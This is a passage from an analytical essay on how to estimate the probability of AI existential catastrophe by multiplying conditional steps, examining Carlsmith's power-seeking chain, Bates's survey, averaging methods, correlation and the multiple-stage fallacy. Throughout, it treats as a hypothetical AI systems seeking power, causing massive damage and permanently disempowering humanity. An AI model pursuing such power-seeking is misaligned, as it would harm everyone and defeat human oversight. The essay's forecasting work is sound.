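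Suppose one person thinks a takeover mechanism has a 10% chance of being real and another thinks it has a 0.1% chance. If they see evidence that both consider twice as likely if the mechanism is real as if it isn't, their estimates rise to about 18% and 0.2%, which still differ by a factor of about 91. Bringing the estimates within a factor of two would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

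The second part of the argument concerns how the event is defined. An existential catastrophe involves a permanent loss, but no finite stretch of history can prove that humanity will never recover. Any workable test must therefore misclassify some futures, and people who choose different tests are estimating the probability of different events. This affects the last two steps in Carlsmith's chain, disempowerment and catastrophe, because both depend on permanence.

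One critic replied that evidence is plentiful, because people who argue about AI risk rely on wider beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday facts bear on all of these. In the critic's view, a patient enough reasoner could use those facts to resolve the dispute. The counterargument was that even a large amount of data doesn't help unless the rival theories predict different data. The proposed solution is for the two sides to agree in advance on an observable precursor and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates.

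The benchmark results suggest that both sides are partly right. On one benchmark, the experts had given the actual outcome 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters gave it, which favours the experts' view of AI progress. No comparable result is available for permanent disempowerment. Splitting the argument into steps therefore helps to show where evidence is most lacking, which is at the late steps where the superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most. The log ratio at such a step still measures a disagreement, but the disagreement may be over which framework to use, and more data of the usual kind won't shrink it quickly.

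### When a tiny estimate is a considered judgement

A very small estimate can still be reasonable. The chance of winning a lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49 is about 1 in 14 million, and we can believe that figure without a record of millions of forecasts because it follows from how the lottery works. A critic could likewise think that a step requires a mechanism that doesn't exist, such as a motive to seize power that training never produces. For that critic, 0.01% may be an accurate report of what they believe, and raising it to 1% would misrepresent their view.

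A very small estimate for a step requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. Suppose the critic would give the step 10% if the argument against the mechanism turned out to be wrong. To give the step 0.01% overall, the critic must then put the chance that the argument is wrong at no more than one in a thousand. That much confidence is easy to accept for the rules of a lottery but much harder for a philosophical argument about the motives of future machines, although a critic with several independent reasons could come closer to it.

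Raising low estimates also discards information. Superforecasters' scores got much worse when Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast under 14% with 7%, so a floor that high would erase distinctions they can make. A floor of 1% discards less, and calculating the overall estimates with and without it shows which ones depend on the smallest step estimates.

Only two of the sixty estimates in the table of Carlsmith and his reviewers are below 1%, and both are Thorstad's: 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Raising them to 1% multiplies his total by 20 and cuts the variance of ln P from 15.7 to 9.9. Alignment difficulty's share of that variance falls from 47% to 39%, while disempowerment's rises from 36% to 39%. Together they still account for 77%, so they outweigh the other four steps however literally one takes his figures. But alignment difficulty's lead over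 disempowerment depends on the difference between his 0.1% and his 0.5%.

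## Uncertainty within each step and the average of the total

A forecaster may give a step 45% because they think alignment is either very hard, which would make the step 90% likely, or fairly easy, which would make it 0.1% likely, and have no idea which is true. The single figure doesn't show this uncertainty, and some people argue that leaving it out makes the total misleadingly high. Their method comes from research on extraterrestrial life.

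### How best guesses created a paradox

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why nobody had seen any aliens. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of a civilisation arising around each one should have produced many by now. Researchers often estimate the number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets and becomes intelligent on a fraction f_i of those. We could detect a fraction f_c of the resulting civilisations, each for L years on average.

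Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. Their simplest illustration has nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each, the chance of a civilisation around any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine draws and repeat this many times, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

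The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a few galaxies with very many civilisations keep the average at 100, while many others have few or none. The results are uneven because the product is only 512 times the best guess even when all nine draws are at the top of the range, while a few draws near zero can make it many thousands of times smaller.

Sandberg and colleagues applied the idea to real estimates by collecting the values that researchers had published for each factor of the Drake equation. They drew one value at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied them and repeated the process many times. The mean of the results is 53 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median is only 100, and 30% of the results are below one. They also ran a version based on their own reading of the science, which gave a mean of 27 million and a median of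 0.32.

In this second version, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, f_l, accounts for about 99% of the variance of log N, by a new calculation from Sandberg and colleagues' distributions. Astronomers know the rate of star formation to within a factor of about ten, but nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry produces life, how much suitable material a young planet has, or how long the process has to work. The rate of the chemistry is the most uncertain of these, because it may depend exponentially on how large and complex the first working molecules had to be. Sandberg and colleagues therefore gave the expected number of times life begins on a planet a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, 41% of the resulting values of N were below one.

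### The same method applied to AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, used the method in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions follow Carlsmith's chain with two main changes. He assumed that somebody had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), which removed the timelines step and the 2070 deadline. He also added a step requiring that nobody had deliberately told the AI to do something catastrophic, because he wanted to exclude misuse.

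| Step, given the earlier ones | Average of all responses | Average of expert responses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
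| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% he got by multiplying the averages. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people who multiply single best guesses overestimate it.

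He explains that no high draw can cancel a low one. Six draws of 60% give a total of about 5%. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even 100% on the last step leaves the total there. A worker who makes few widgets on Monday can catch up on Tuesday, but a later step can't make up for a low probability because no step can exceed 100%.

To find out which step matters most, Bates compared the draws behind simulated results below 3% with those behind results above 35%. The draws for incentives were similar in both groups, but those for disempowerment and deliberate misuse differed greatly. Because a world of deliberate misuse would not be safe, he recommends studying disempowerment, especially whether its probability is below about 50%. The summary of the version he entered for a prize instead names alignment difficulty as the best early sign, although the results in the same document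 point to disempowerment.

Disempowerment also explains most of the difference between the experts and the whole group. On a log scale, it accounts for 62% of the gap between 18.7% and 29.6%, compared with 23% for deliberate misuse and 8% for alignment difficulty. The incentives step has a negative share because the experts were a little less confident about it than the others.

When Bates used only the experts' answers, or an adjusted set of estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the results fell below 3%, instead of about half. When he took Carlsmith's own numbers and varied each by no more than 1%, the long tail of low results disappeared. That is a good sign that he programmed the method correctly and that the tail comes from the spread of the answers, but it doesn't show that the spread makes a catastrophe less likely.

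The essay won $25,000 of the $225,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded to six contest entries. Schukraft (2023) warned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and several readers attacked this essay in the comments.

### Spread alone does not lower the expected risk

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%, independently of the other. There are four equally likely combinations:

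| First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 33% | 10.89% |

Three of the four totals are below 1%, which is the skew that Bates found. But their arithmetic mean is 3.24%, exactly what we get by multiplying the two average step probabilities of 18%. This always happens when the steps' values are independent. If X and Y are the uncertain probabilities of two steps, and E stands for the arithmetic mean, then

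E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y]

Anyone who starts with the right mean for each step can therefore multiply the means and ignore the spread, because the many low totals and the few high ones average to exactly that product.

The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very low probabilities than the arithmetic mean. If the probability for the alignment step is equally likely to be 90% or 0.1%, its arithmetic mean is 45% and its geometric mean is 3%. With Carlsmith's numbers for the other five steps, the total is 11.6% if alignment is hard and 0.013% if it is easy. The arithmetic mean of these totals is 5.8%, slightly more than Carlsmith's own 5.1%, while the geometric mean is 0.39%. Changing the 0.1% to 0.001% would cut the geometric mean by a factor of ten but leave the arithmetic mean at 5.8%.

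The comparison with aliens fails here because the Drake equation gives an expected number of civilisations, while an AI risk chain gives a probability. A high expected number is compatible with a high chance of zero. Bates borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin to decide whether to create 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but half the time the universe is empty. Ted Sanders made this point in the comments on Schukraft's announcement, adding that it makes much less sense to split a probability into probabilities of probabilities and then take their geometric mean. If a coin toss decides whether the AI risk is 0% or 100%, the risk is 50%, with nothing further to convert.

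Sanders softened his criticism after rereading the essay, because the numbers Bates averaged came from different forecasters rather than from an arbitrary division of one forecast. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought the headline estimate should have been the arithmetic mean of the simulated results, about 9.7%.

### Why multiplying the averages gave 18.7%

If spread doesn't lower the expected risk, the simulated mean of 9.7% should match the product of the step averages. The product in the survey table is almost twice as high because the table averages each step using the geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability, instead of the arithmetic mean. Bates confirmed this method to commenters.

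The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 99% is odds of 99. Answers of 10%, 50% and 99% have an arithmetic mean of 53%. Their odds are 0.11, 1 and 99, which have a geometric mean of 2.2, or a probability of 69%. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers very near 100%, as it does to answers very near zero.

At a commenter's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the steps and got 9.74%. The simulation gave 9.65%, and he attributed the small difference to missing answers. The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore has two parts. The estimate drops from 18.7% to 9.7% because the first figure uses a kind of average that raised the steps, many of which had answers near 100%. The further drop to 1.6% occurs because the same kind of average lowers the totals, many of which are near zero. Neither part shows that people who multiply their best guesses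 overestimate the risk.

| Calculation from the survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Step averages (geometric means of odds), multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own product, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Step averages (arithmetic means), multiplied | 9.74% |
| Simulated results, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
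| Simulated results, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

### Shuffling the answers

The arithmetic mean of the respondents' own products is 17.3%, well above the simulated 9.65%. Both figures use the same answers, but the simulation combines one person's answer for the first step with somebody else's for the second, and so on. This lowers the result because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others too, and mixing answers from different people removes that correlation.

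An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If we shuffle their answers, most of the simulated forecasters are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others, and the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. In general,

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

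so a positive covariance makes the true mean higher than the product of the means.

The estimates from Carlsmith and his nine reviewers show the same effect. The arithmetic mean of their ten totals is 10.6%, but multiplying the mean of each step gives 5.6%. The geometric mean of the total probabilities is 1.4% with or without shuffling, because the logarithm of each total is the sum of the logarithms of its steps, and the average of those sums is the same however the steps are combined. Bates's geometric mean falls from 2.3% to 1.6% with shuffling, mainly because he averaged odds, which gives more weight to the few very high totals, and shuffling separates the high step estimates that produced them.

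Jaime Sevilla, also commenting on Schukraft's announcement, thought the essay's central mistake was assuming independence. He would have calculated each respondent's total first and then combined the totals. Bates had called correlation the strongest argument against his own method. He told an earlier critic that the survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but that most of the correlation involved the alignment question, and that merging some of the steps left the skew in place. He thought an error of around 50% was tolerable when people disagree by factors of ten or more.

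That reply defends his claim that the results are skewed, but does less to defend his claim about the level of risk. Shuffling reduced the arithmetic mean by 44% and changed the proportion of results that look safe. By Bates's count, ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%, and some of them gave three or four, for a total of 19 such answers. Scattering those 19 answers at random puts at least one in about 40% of the simulated chains.

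The one good reason to shuffle is that combining different people's answers might cancel an error if the answers are correlated only because some people are gloomy by temperament. But if they are correlated because respondents have different, coherent pictures of how AI will develop, shuffling replaces those pictures with combinations that nobody believes. For example, someone who thinks AI abilities will improve very suddenly has a reason to expect both alignment and containment to fail.

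Dependence between the events themselves is a different matter, because each step's probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it does affect which probability to choose. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which four layers of protection must all fail. Someone with no information might give each layer a 50% chance of failing, for a total of 6.25%. The last two layers are alignment and oversight, which means detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Grossi points out that the best methods of oversight may themselves rely on aligned AI. If half of the methods do, that half is useless once alignment has failed, so the chance that oversight also fails rises to 75% and the total to 9.4%. The exact figure depends on treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial.

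### How much the most optimistic answers count

A critic objected that Bates's method lets optimistic outliers count for too much, noting that two of the three lowest numbers in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers came from one person. Bates replied that his main result came from the survey, where the low answers were less concentrated. At another commenter's request, he dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The results were still skewed, but far fewer were extremely low. Bates called this an important limitation that he had overlooked, and said he didn't know enough about AI to judge whether the extreme answers should be dropped.

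Leaving Thorstad's total out of the ten from Carlsmith and his reviewers raises the geometric mean from 1.4% to 4.7%. It raises the arithmetic mean only from 10.6% to 11.8%, and the median from 4.3% to 5.1%.

Sanders considered it a clear defect that a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. He left less extreme answers alone, so an answer of 0.1% counted as more sceptical than an answer of 0%, which had become 1%. Sevilla thought that anyone who says 0% isn't taking the question seriously, and suggested moving the most extreme answers to the 5th and 95th percentiles.

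Sevilla added that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. If one expert in ten says 90%, the mean can't be below 9%, even if the other nine are very confident that the risk is tiny. Leaving Kokotajlo out of the ten reduces their arithmetic mean from 10.6% to 6.9%.

### Which average to use

When one person is uncertain about a step's probability, the probability to act on is the arithmetic mean of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. You have a 1% chance of winning in the first case and a 49% chance in the second, so your overall chance is 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose would earn you $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you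 would estimate your chance at 9% and refuse the bet.

Combining the forecasts of several people is less straightforward. Each person already has a forecast, and the aim is to find the single one that makes best use of what they all know. Sevilla reports that the geometric mean of odds has performed best in tests on complex events, and sees no clear reason to treat AI risk differently. Combining the respondents' own totals in Bates's survey this way gives 2.3%. However, those tests used questions with known answers, and Sevilla doubts that a survey of this kind is strong evidence about AI. Someone who thinks that one of the respondents has the right model, but doesn't know which, should use the arithmetic mean, which is 17.3%.

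Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution. He points out that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that orders trousers to fit the average won't sell any. When a few high results dominate the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean describe a typical result better. A log-scale comparison of the steps also explains differences in the typical result. It can give great importance to a step that is equally likely to be 90% or 0.1%, even though replacing that step with a flat 45% would leave the expected risk almost unchanged.

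The distribution also matters to anyone who can learn more before acting. Bates compares the problem to buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, then learning from a builder that the chance is 50% for houses wired by Smith and 1% for all others. If you must decide today whether to insure the house, you need the 10% average. If you can first find out who wired it, you might sell the house if it was Smith, or skip the expensive insurance if it wasn't. Either is better than paying to insure against a 10% risk, because no house actually has that risk.

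The survey doesn't show how much of the disagreement about AI concerns facts that are already fixed but unknown, because each respondent gave a single number for each step. A respondent might answer 50% because they think alignment is already bound to be either easy or nearly impossible, and research could reveal which, or because they think the outcome depends on political decisions that nobody will make for years.

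## Conditional estimates and where the chain is cut

An appendix to Carlsmith's report makes the same argument in three steps instead of six, and the total is still about 5%. Another author might have used ten steps, or put them in a different order. A step's log share therefore depends on how the argument is divided and ordered, as well as on what the two forecasters believe.

### Merging and splitting steps

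Merging neighbouring steps adds their log ratios and leaves the gap between the totals unchanged, but it can change the ranking of the steps.

In Carlsmith's disagreement with the superforecasters, alignment difficulty has a log share of −12% and high-impact failures have 30%. We can merge these into one step, in which alignment proves difficult and the resulting systems do a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's probability for this step is 0.40 × 0.65 = 26%, and the superforecasters' is 0.58 × 0.25 = 14.5%. The ratio is 1.8 and the log share is 18%. High-impact failures ranked second on their own, but the merged step ranks third, behind the final premise at 27%. The merged list also no longer shows that the superforecasters expect alignment to be harder than Carlsmith does.

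One commenter on *Reviews of “Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?”* merged the last three steps because splitting them up didn't help his intuitions. With those steps merged, the combined step would account for 122% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, and every other step would have a negative share.

Splitting a step has the opposite effect. Disempowerment contributes a factor of 8, or 65% of the gap. If we divided it into three stages that each contributed a factor of 2, each stage would account for 22%. High-impact failures would then rank first with 30%, even though nobody's opinion about AI had changed.

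Merging steps can also reveal agreement. Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty 15% and high-impact failures 50%, while Anonymous 1 gave them 80% and 10%. Garfinkel's numbers multiply to 7.5% and Anonymous 1's to 8%, even though the two reviewers seem to disagree sharply about each step. Both expect people to deal with the problem before it does enormous damage, but they apply that optimism to different steps.

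Comparing cumulative probabilities measures the disagreement in a way that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Carlsmith gives a 13.5% chance that the chain reaches a trillion dollars of damage, and the superforecasters give 10.4%, a ratio of 1.3. For permanent disempowerment, the figures are 5.4% and 0.5%, a ratio of 10.4. The ratio therefore grows eightfold between those two events. By contrast, disempowerment has the largest share of the disagreement only for a particular list of steps.

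### Changing the order

The order of the steps matters because each probability assumes the steps before it. The chance that two events both happen can be written in two ways:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

In Carlsmith's list, the difficulty of alignment comes before high-impact failures, so the chance of failures is estimated on the assumption that alignment is difficult. We could instead estimate the chance of the failures first, and then the chance that alignment was difficult if they happened. To calculate these new probabilities, we also need the chance of such failures if alignment turns out not to be difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that Carlsmith and the superforecasters would both put it at 10%.

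| Order | Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| | High-impact failures, given difficulty | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Reversed | High-impact failures | 32% | 19% | 17% |
| | Alignment difficulty, given failures | 81% | 78% | 1% |

In the reversed order, the disagreement about alignment almost disappears. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, both sides would conclude that alignment was probably difficult. They still disagree about how likely such damage is.

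In the extreme case, the whole chain is reversed, and the first question is whether all six steps lead to an existential catastrophe. If they do, the earlier steps have happened by definition, so everyone gives each of them 100%, and the first question accounts for the entire gap between estimates. This order doesn't help find the source of a disagreement, but its arithmetic is as valid as Carlsmith's. His order is more informative because it roughly follows the order of events, and people's reasons concern what would happen next.

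### Counting one doubt several times

A person who doubts an early step still has to estimate the later ones as if that step held. This is hard, and a low estimate for a later step may only be the earlier doubt counted again.

Suppose Emma gives 70% to an optimistic view of AI, on which each of three steps has a 20% chance, and 30% to a pessimistic view, on which each has a 90% chance. Her probability for the first step is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%. If that step happens, it is evidence for the pessimistic view, and her probability for that view should rise from 30% to 66%. Her probability for the second step should then also be 66%. If the second step happens too, the same reasoning puts her probability for the third at 83%.

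| | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the optimistic view is right | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| If the pessimistic view is right | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Emma, conditioning correctly | 41% | 66% | 83% | 22.4% |
| Emma, failing to condition | 41% | 41% | 41% | 6.9% |

If Emma forgets to condition, her total is less than a third of what it should be.

The mistake also changes where Emma seems to disagree with other people. Felix is certain of the pessimistic view, so his total is 72.9%. If Emma conditions correctly, their totals differ by a factor of 3.3, and the three steps account for 67%, 26% and 7% of the difference on a log scale. If she doesn't, the totals differ by a factor of 10.6, and each step accounts for a third. Emma and Felix disagree only about which view is right, but the second calculation counts that disagreement three times.

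If two forecasters disagree because of one underlying doubt, correct conditioning should bring their estimates for the later steps closer together. Carlsmith and the superforecasters instead gave fairly similar estimates for the first three steps and very different ones for the last three. Either their later disagreements concern something that the early steps provide little evidence about, such as how well governments respond to disasters, or someone did not condition on the early steps.

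The superforecasters may have repeated the doubt behind their 25% for high-impact failures when they gave disempowerment 5%. A forecaster may expect companies and governments to stop dangerous systems before those systems do a trillion dollars of damage, but the disempowerment step assumes that those efforts have already failed once, on a huge scale. The 5% can't merely reflect a repeated doubt about whether alignment is difficult, because the superforecasters gave the alignment step a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

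In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares writes that he thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, the probability of disempowerment given such damage should be close to 100%. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising his own estimate to reflect a stronger connection between the two steps.

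Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment raises the same question, because he doubted both instrumental convergence and the permanence of any disempowerment. This step assumes that AI systems have already sought power and caused enormous damage, so doubts about instrumental convergence can no longer lower the estimate much, though doubts about permanence still can. If his doubts about instrumental convergence helped lower the figure to 0.5%, and the correct figure were 5%, his total would rise tenfold but still be about 23,000 times lower than Carlsmith's.

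### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through, from the early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each stage, which made the chance of getting through all six about 1.6%.

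By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. In a Facebook post that spring, later republished as *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the example to criticise the whole method. He names three errors:

- People multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages, or they try to assume them and don't adjust far enough. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a person's mind less than seeing him do it.
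- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
- They prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. A sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to add stages.

Yudkowsky didn't think the second error mattered much to Silver's forecast. But a later, more cautious account, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage wasn't needed.

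The third error is hard to avoid for people who have learned to distrust their own confidence. The market price of 74% implied roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky notes that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

The comparison between 25% and 74% is better evidence of Silver's mistake than Trump's victory is, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but it still overstates the mistake. In March, traders knew how large Trump's victories had been and how his rivals were doing. In August, Silver could only suppose that Trump had passed four stages, perhaps narrowly, so even a perfect forecaster might have given him less than a 74% chance of passing the last two. The example is also a single case, chosen because the result was surprising, and multiplied forecasts that gave a low probability to something that then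 didn't happen don't get the same attention.

Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their totals will drift towards 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that the number mostly came from the method. But Carlsmith's estimates for the individual steps range from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%, so they aren't all near 50%.

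Soares also tried both lists. His three-step estimates multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for Carlsmith's six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to adjust fully. The drop is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, since even the lower total is 13 times Carlsmith's.

The bias can also make a catastrophe look more likely, if survival is treated as requiring many steps. Soares imagines somebody who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. Harms gives a more extreme example, in which someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving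 superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

### In defence of multiplying

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct overall probability. The errors Yudkowsky describes are in the numbers people put into it and in their choice of steps.

Jeff Kaufman wrote a blog post estimating the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier ones. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would probably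 have very cheap computers. He was also not looking for a low answer, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

Kaufman agrees that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and sees this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He also accepts the criticism that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. He later removed most of that.

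Kaufman still thinks the method usually helps. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, by estimating how many get through each step. He says these predictions do much better than a single guess at the final number. A business can measure what fraction of people get through each step and correct its estimates, but nobody can do this for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

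Forecasters use the method for one-off events too. In a discussion of Kaufman's reply, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that the project's top forecasters used it "all the time" and that nobody considered it inaccurate. This is one person's memory rather than a test, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. AI forecasters also use the method. One system described in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing a "conjunctive chain of requirements".

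The same dispute arose over the five-step estimate of 2.6% by Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger knew about the fallacy and had tried to avoid it by making each number conditional. Harms objected in particular to the blogger's appeal to an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general impression of how uncertain such things are. Harms argued that by the later steps, the forecaster is imagining a very specific world and should reason about that world.

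The blogger assigns 30% to each of the two alignment steps. If ordinary training fails, alignment is harder than the blogger expected, which is a reason to expect trouble with more sophisticated methods too. If the second probability should be 60%, the total doubles to 5.2%.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that arguments differ in how many separate things they really require. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require several unlikely events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. The skill lies in dividing an argument "at the joints". If one underlying fact would make several steps likely together, Carlsmith would make that fact a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, that fact might have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

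The first premise would be that the pessimistic view is right, which Emma puts at 30% and Felix at 100%. If it is right, both give 90% to each of the three steps. The new premise accounts for the whole gap in their estimates, apart from the small risk that Emma sees on the optimistic view. This describes their disagreement better than either of the earlier sets of log shares, but it requires knowing in advance what the underlying disagreement is.

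### Why people's estimates rise and fall together

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) looks for underlying disagreements in the probability estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers. It converts each estimate to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and calculates how strongly each pair of steps is correlated across the reviewers. Most of the correlations are positive, so a reviewer who gives one step a high probability tends to give other steps high probabilities too. The author warns readers to put almost no trust in the post's significance test, partly because the correlations aren't independent.

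The post suggests that general beliefs affect several steps. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life may expect AI abilities to jump too, which would make alignment difficulty and disempowerment more likely. Someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives may give high probabilities to incentives and high-impact failures.

The estimates for both pairs of steps are positively correlated in the table of Carlsmith and his reviewers. Without Thorstad, whose extreme numbers would dominate, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimates is about 0.75 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second. Covariances make up half of the variance of ln P among the remaining nine people, so the pattern doesn't come from Thorstad alone. But the estimates for high-impact failures are negatively correlated with those for timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment,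 largely because of Anonymous 1.

Estimates for different steps can be positively correlated even when everyone conditions correctly on the earlier steps, because people with different general beliefs tend to differ in the same direction on several steps. The correlations do show that the disagreements about the six steps are related. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 25% of the variance among the nine, but some of both shares may come from a single dispute about how suddenly AI will improve.

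According to the post, if you have lost money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer, you should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if you have found no flaw in your reasoning about any of the companies. Similarly, if the first three steps of someone else's argument came true after you had called them unlikely, you should trust that person more about the fourth. Few people make this adjustment when they are only imagining that the first three came true.

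### Direct estimates as a check

If forecasters condition correctly, the product of their steps should match their direct estimate of the same event. Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy to the superforecasters and asked whether their multiplied estimate differed from the one they would have given directly. The question is reprinted in *Reviews of “Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?”*.

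The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, while their six medians multiply to 0.21%. The direct estimate is 4.8 times that product, and Carlsmith's product of 5.1% is 5.1 times the direct estimate. On a log scale, almost half of the 25-fold gap between Carlsmith's product and the superforecasters' product is therefore the gap between the superforecasters' direct estimate and their own product.

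This affects the ranking of the steps. If the direct estimate is right, at least one of the six medians is too low. Raising disempowerment from 5% to 24% would bring the product to 1%. High-impact failures would then have the largest share of the remaining gap, at 58%, followed by the final premise at 53% and disempowerment at 31%. Raising each of the last three steps by the same factor instead would keep disempowerment first, at 95%.

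Failing to condition could explain the gap, but so could the use of medians, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people give two steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each step is 30%, so the medians multiply to 9%. The three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 9%, with a median of 18%. Other answers can produce a gap in the opposite direction. Multiplying each superforecaster's numbers before taking the median would remove this effect.

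Rounding could also matter, since a person who thinks in whole percentages may answer 1% when their estimates for the steps multiply to 0.2%. Other routes to catastrophe should matter less, because the question covered only worlds where all six premises are true, though some superforecasters may have answered a broader question.

Kokotajlo's numbers avoid the problem with medians because they come from one person. His direct estimate is 65%, and his estimates for the six steps multiply to 43.5%. To raise that product to 65% while keeping his 77% for timelines, he would need the other five estimates to multiply to 84% instead of 57%, an average of about 97% each. Yudkowsky says people are reluctant to give conditional estimates this close to certainty.

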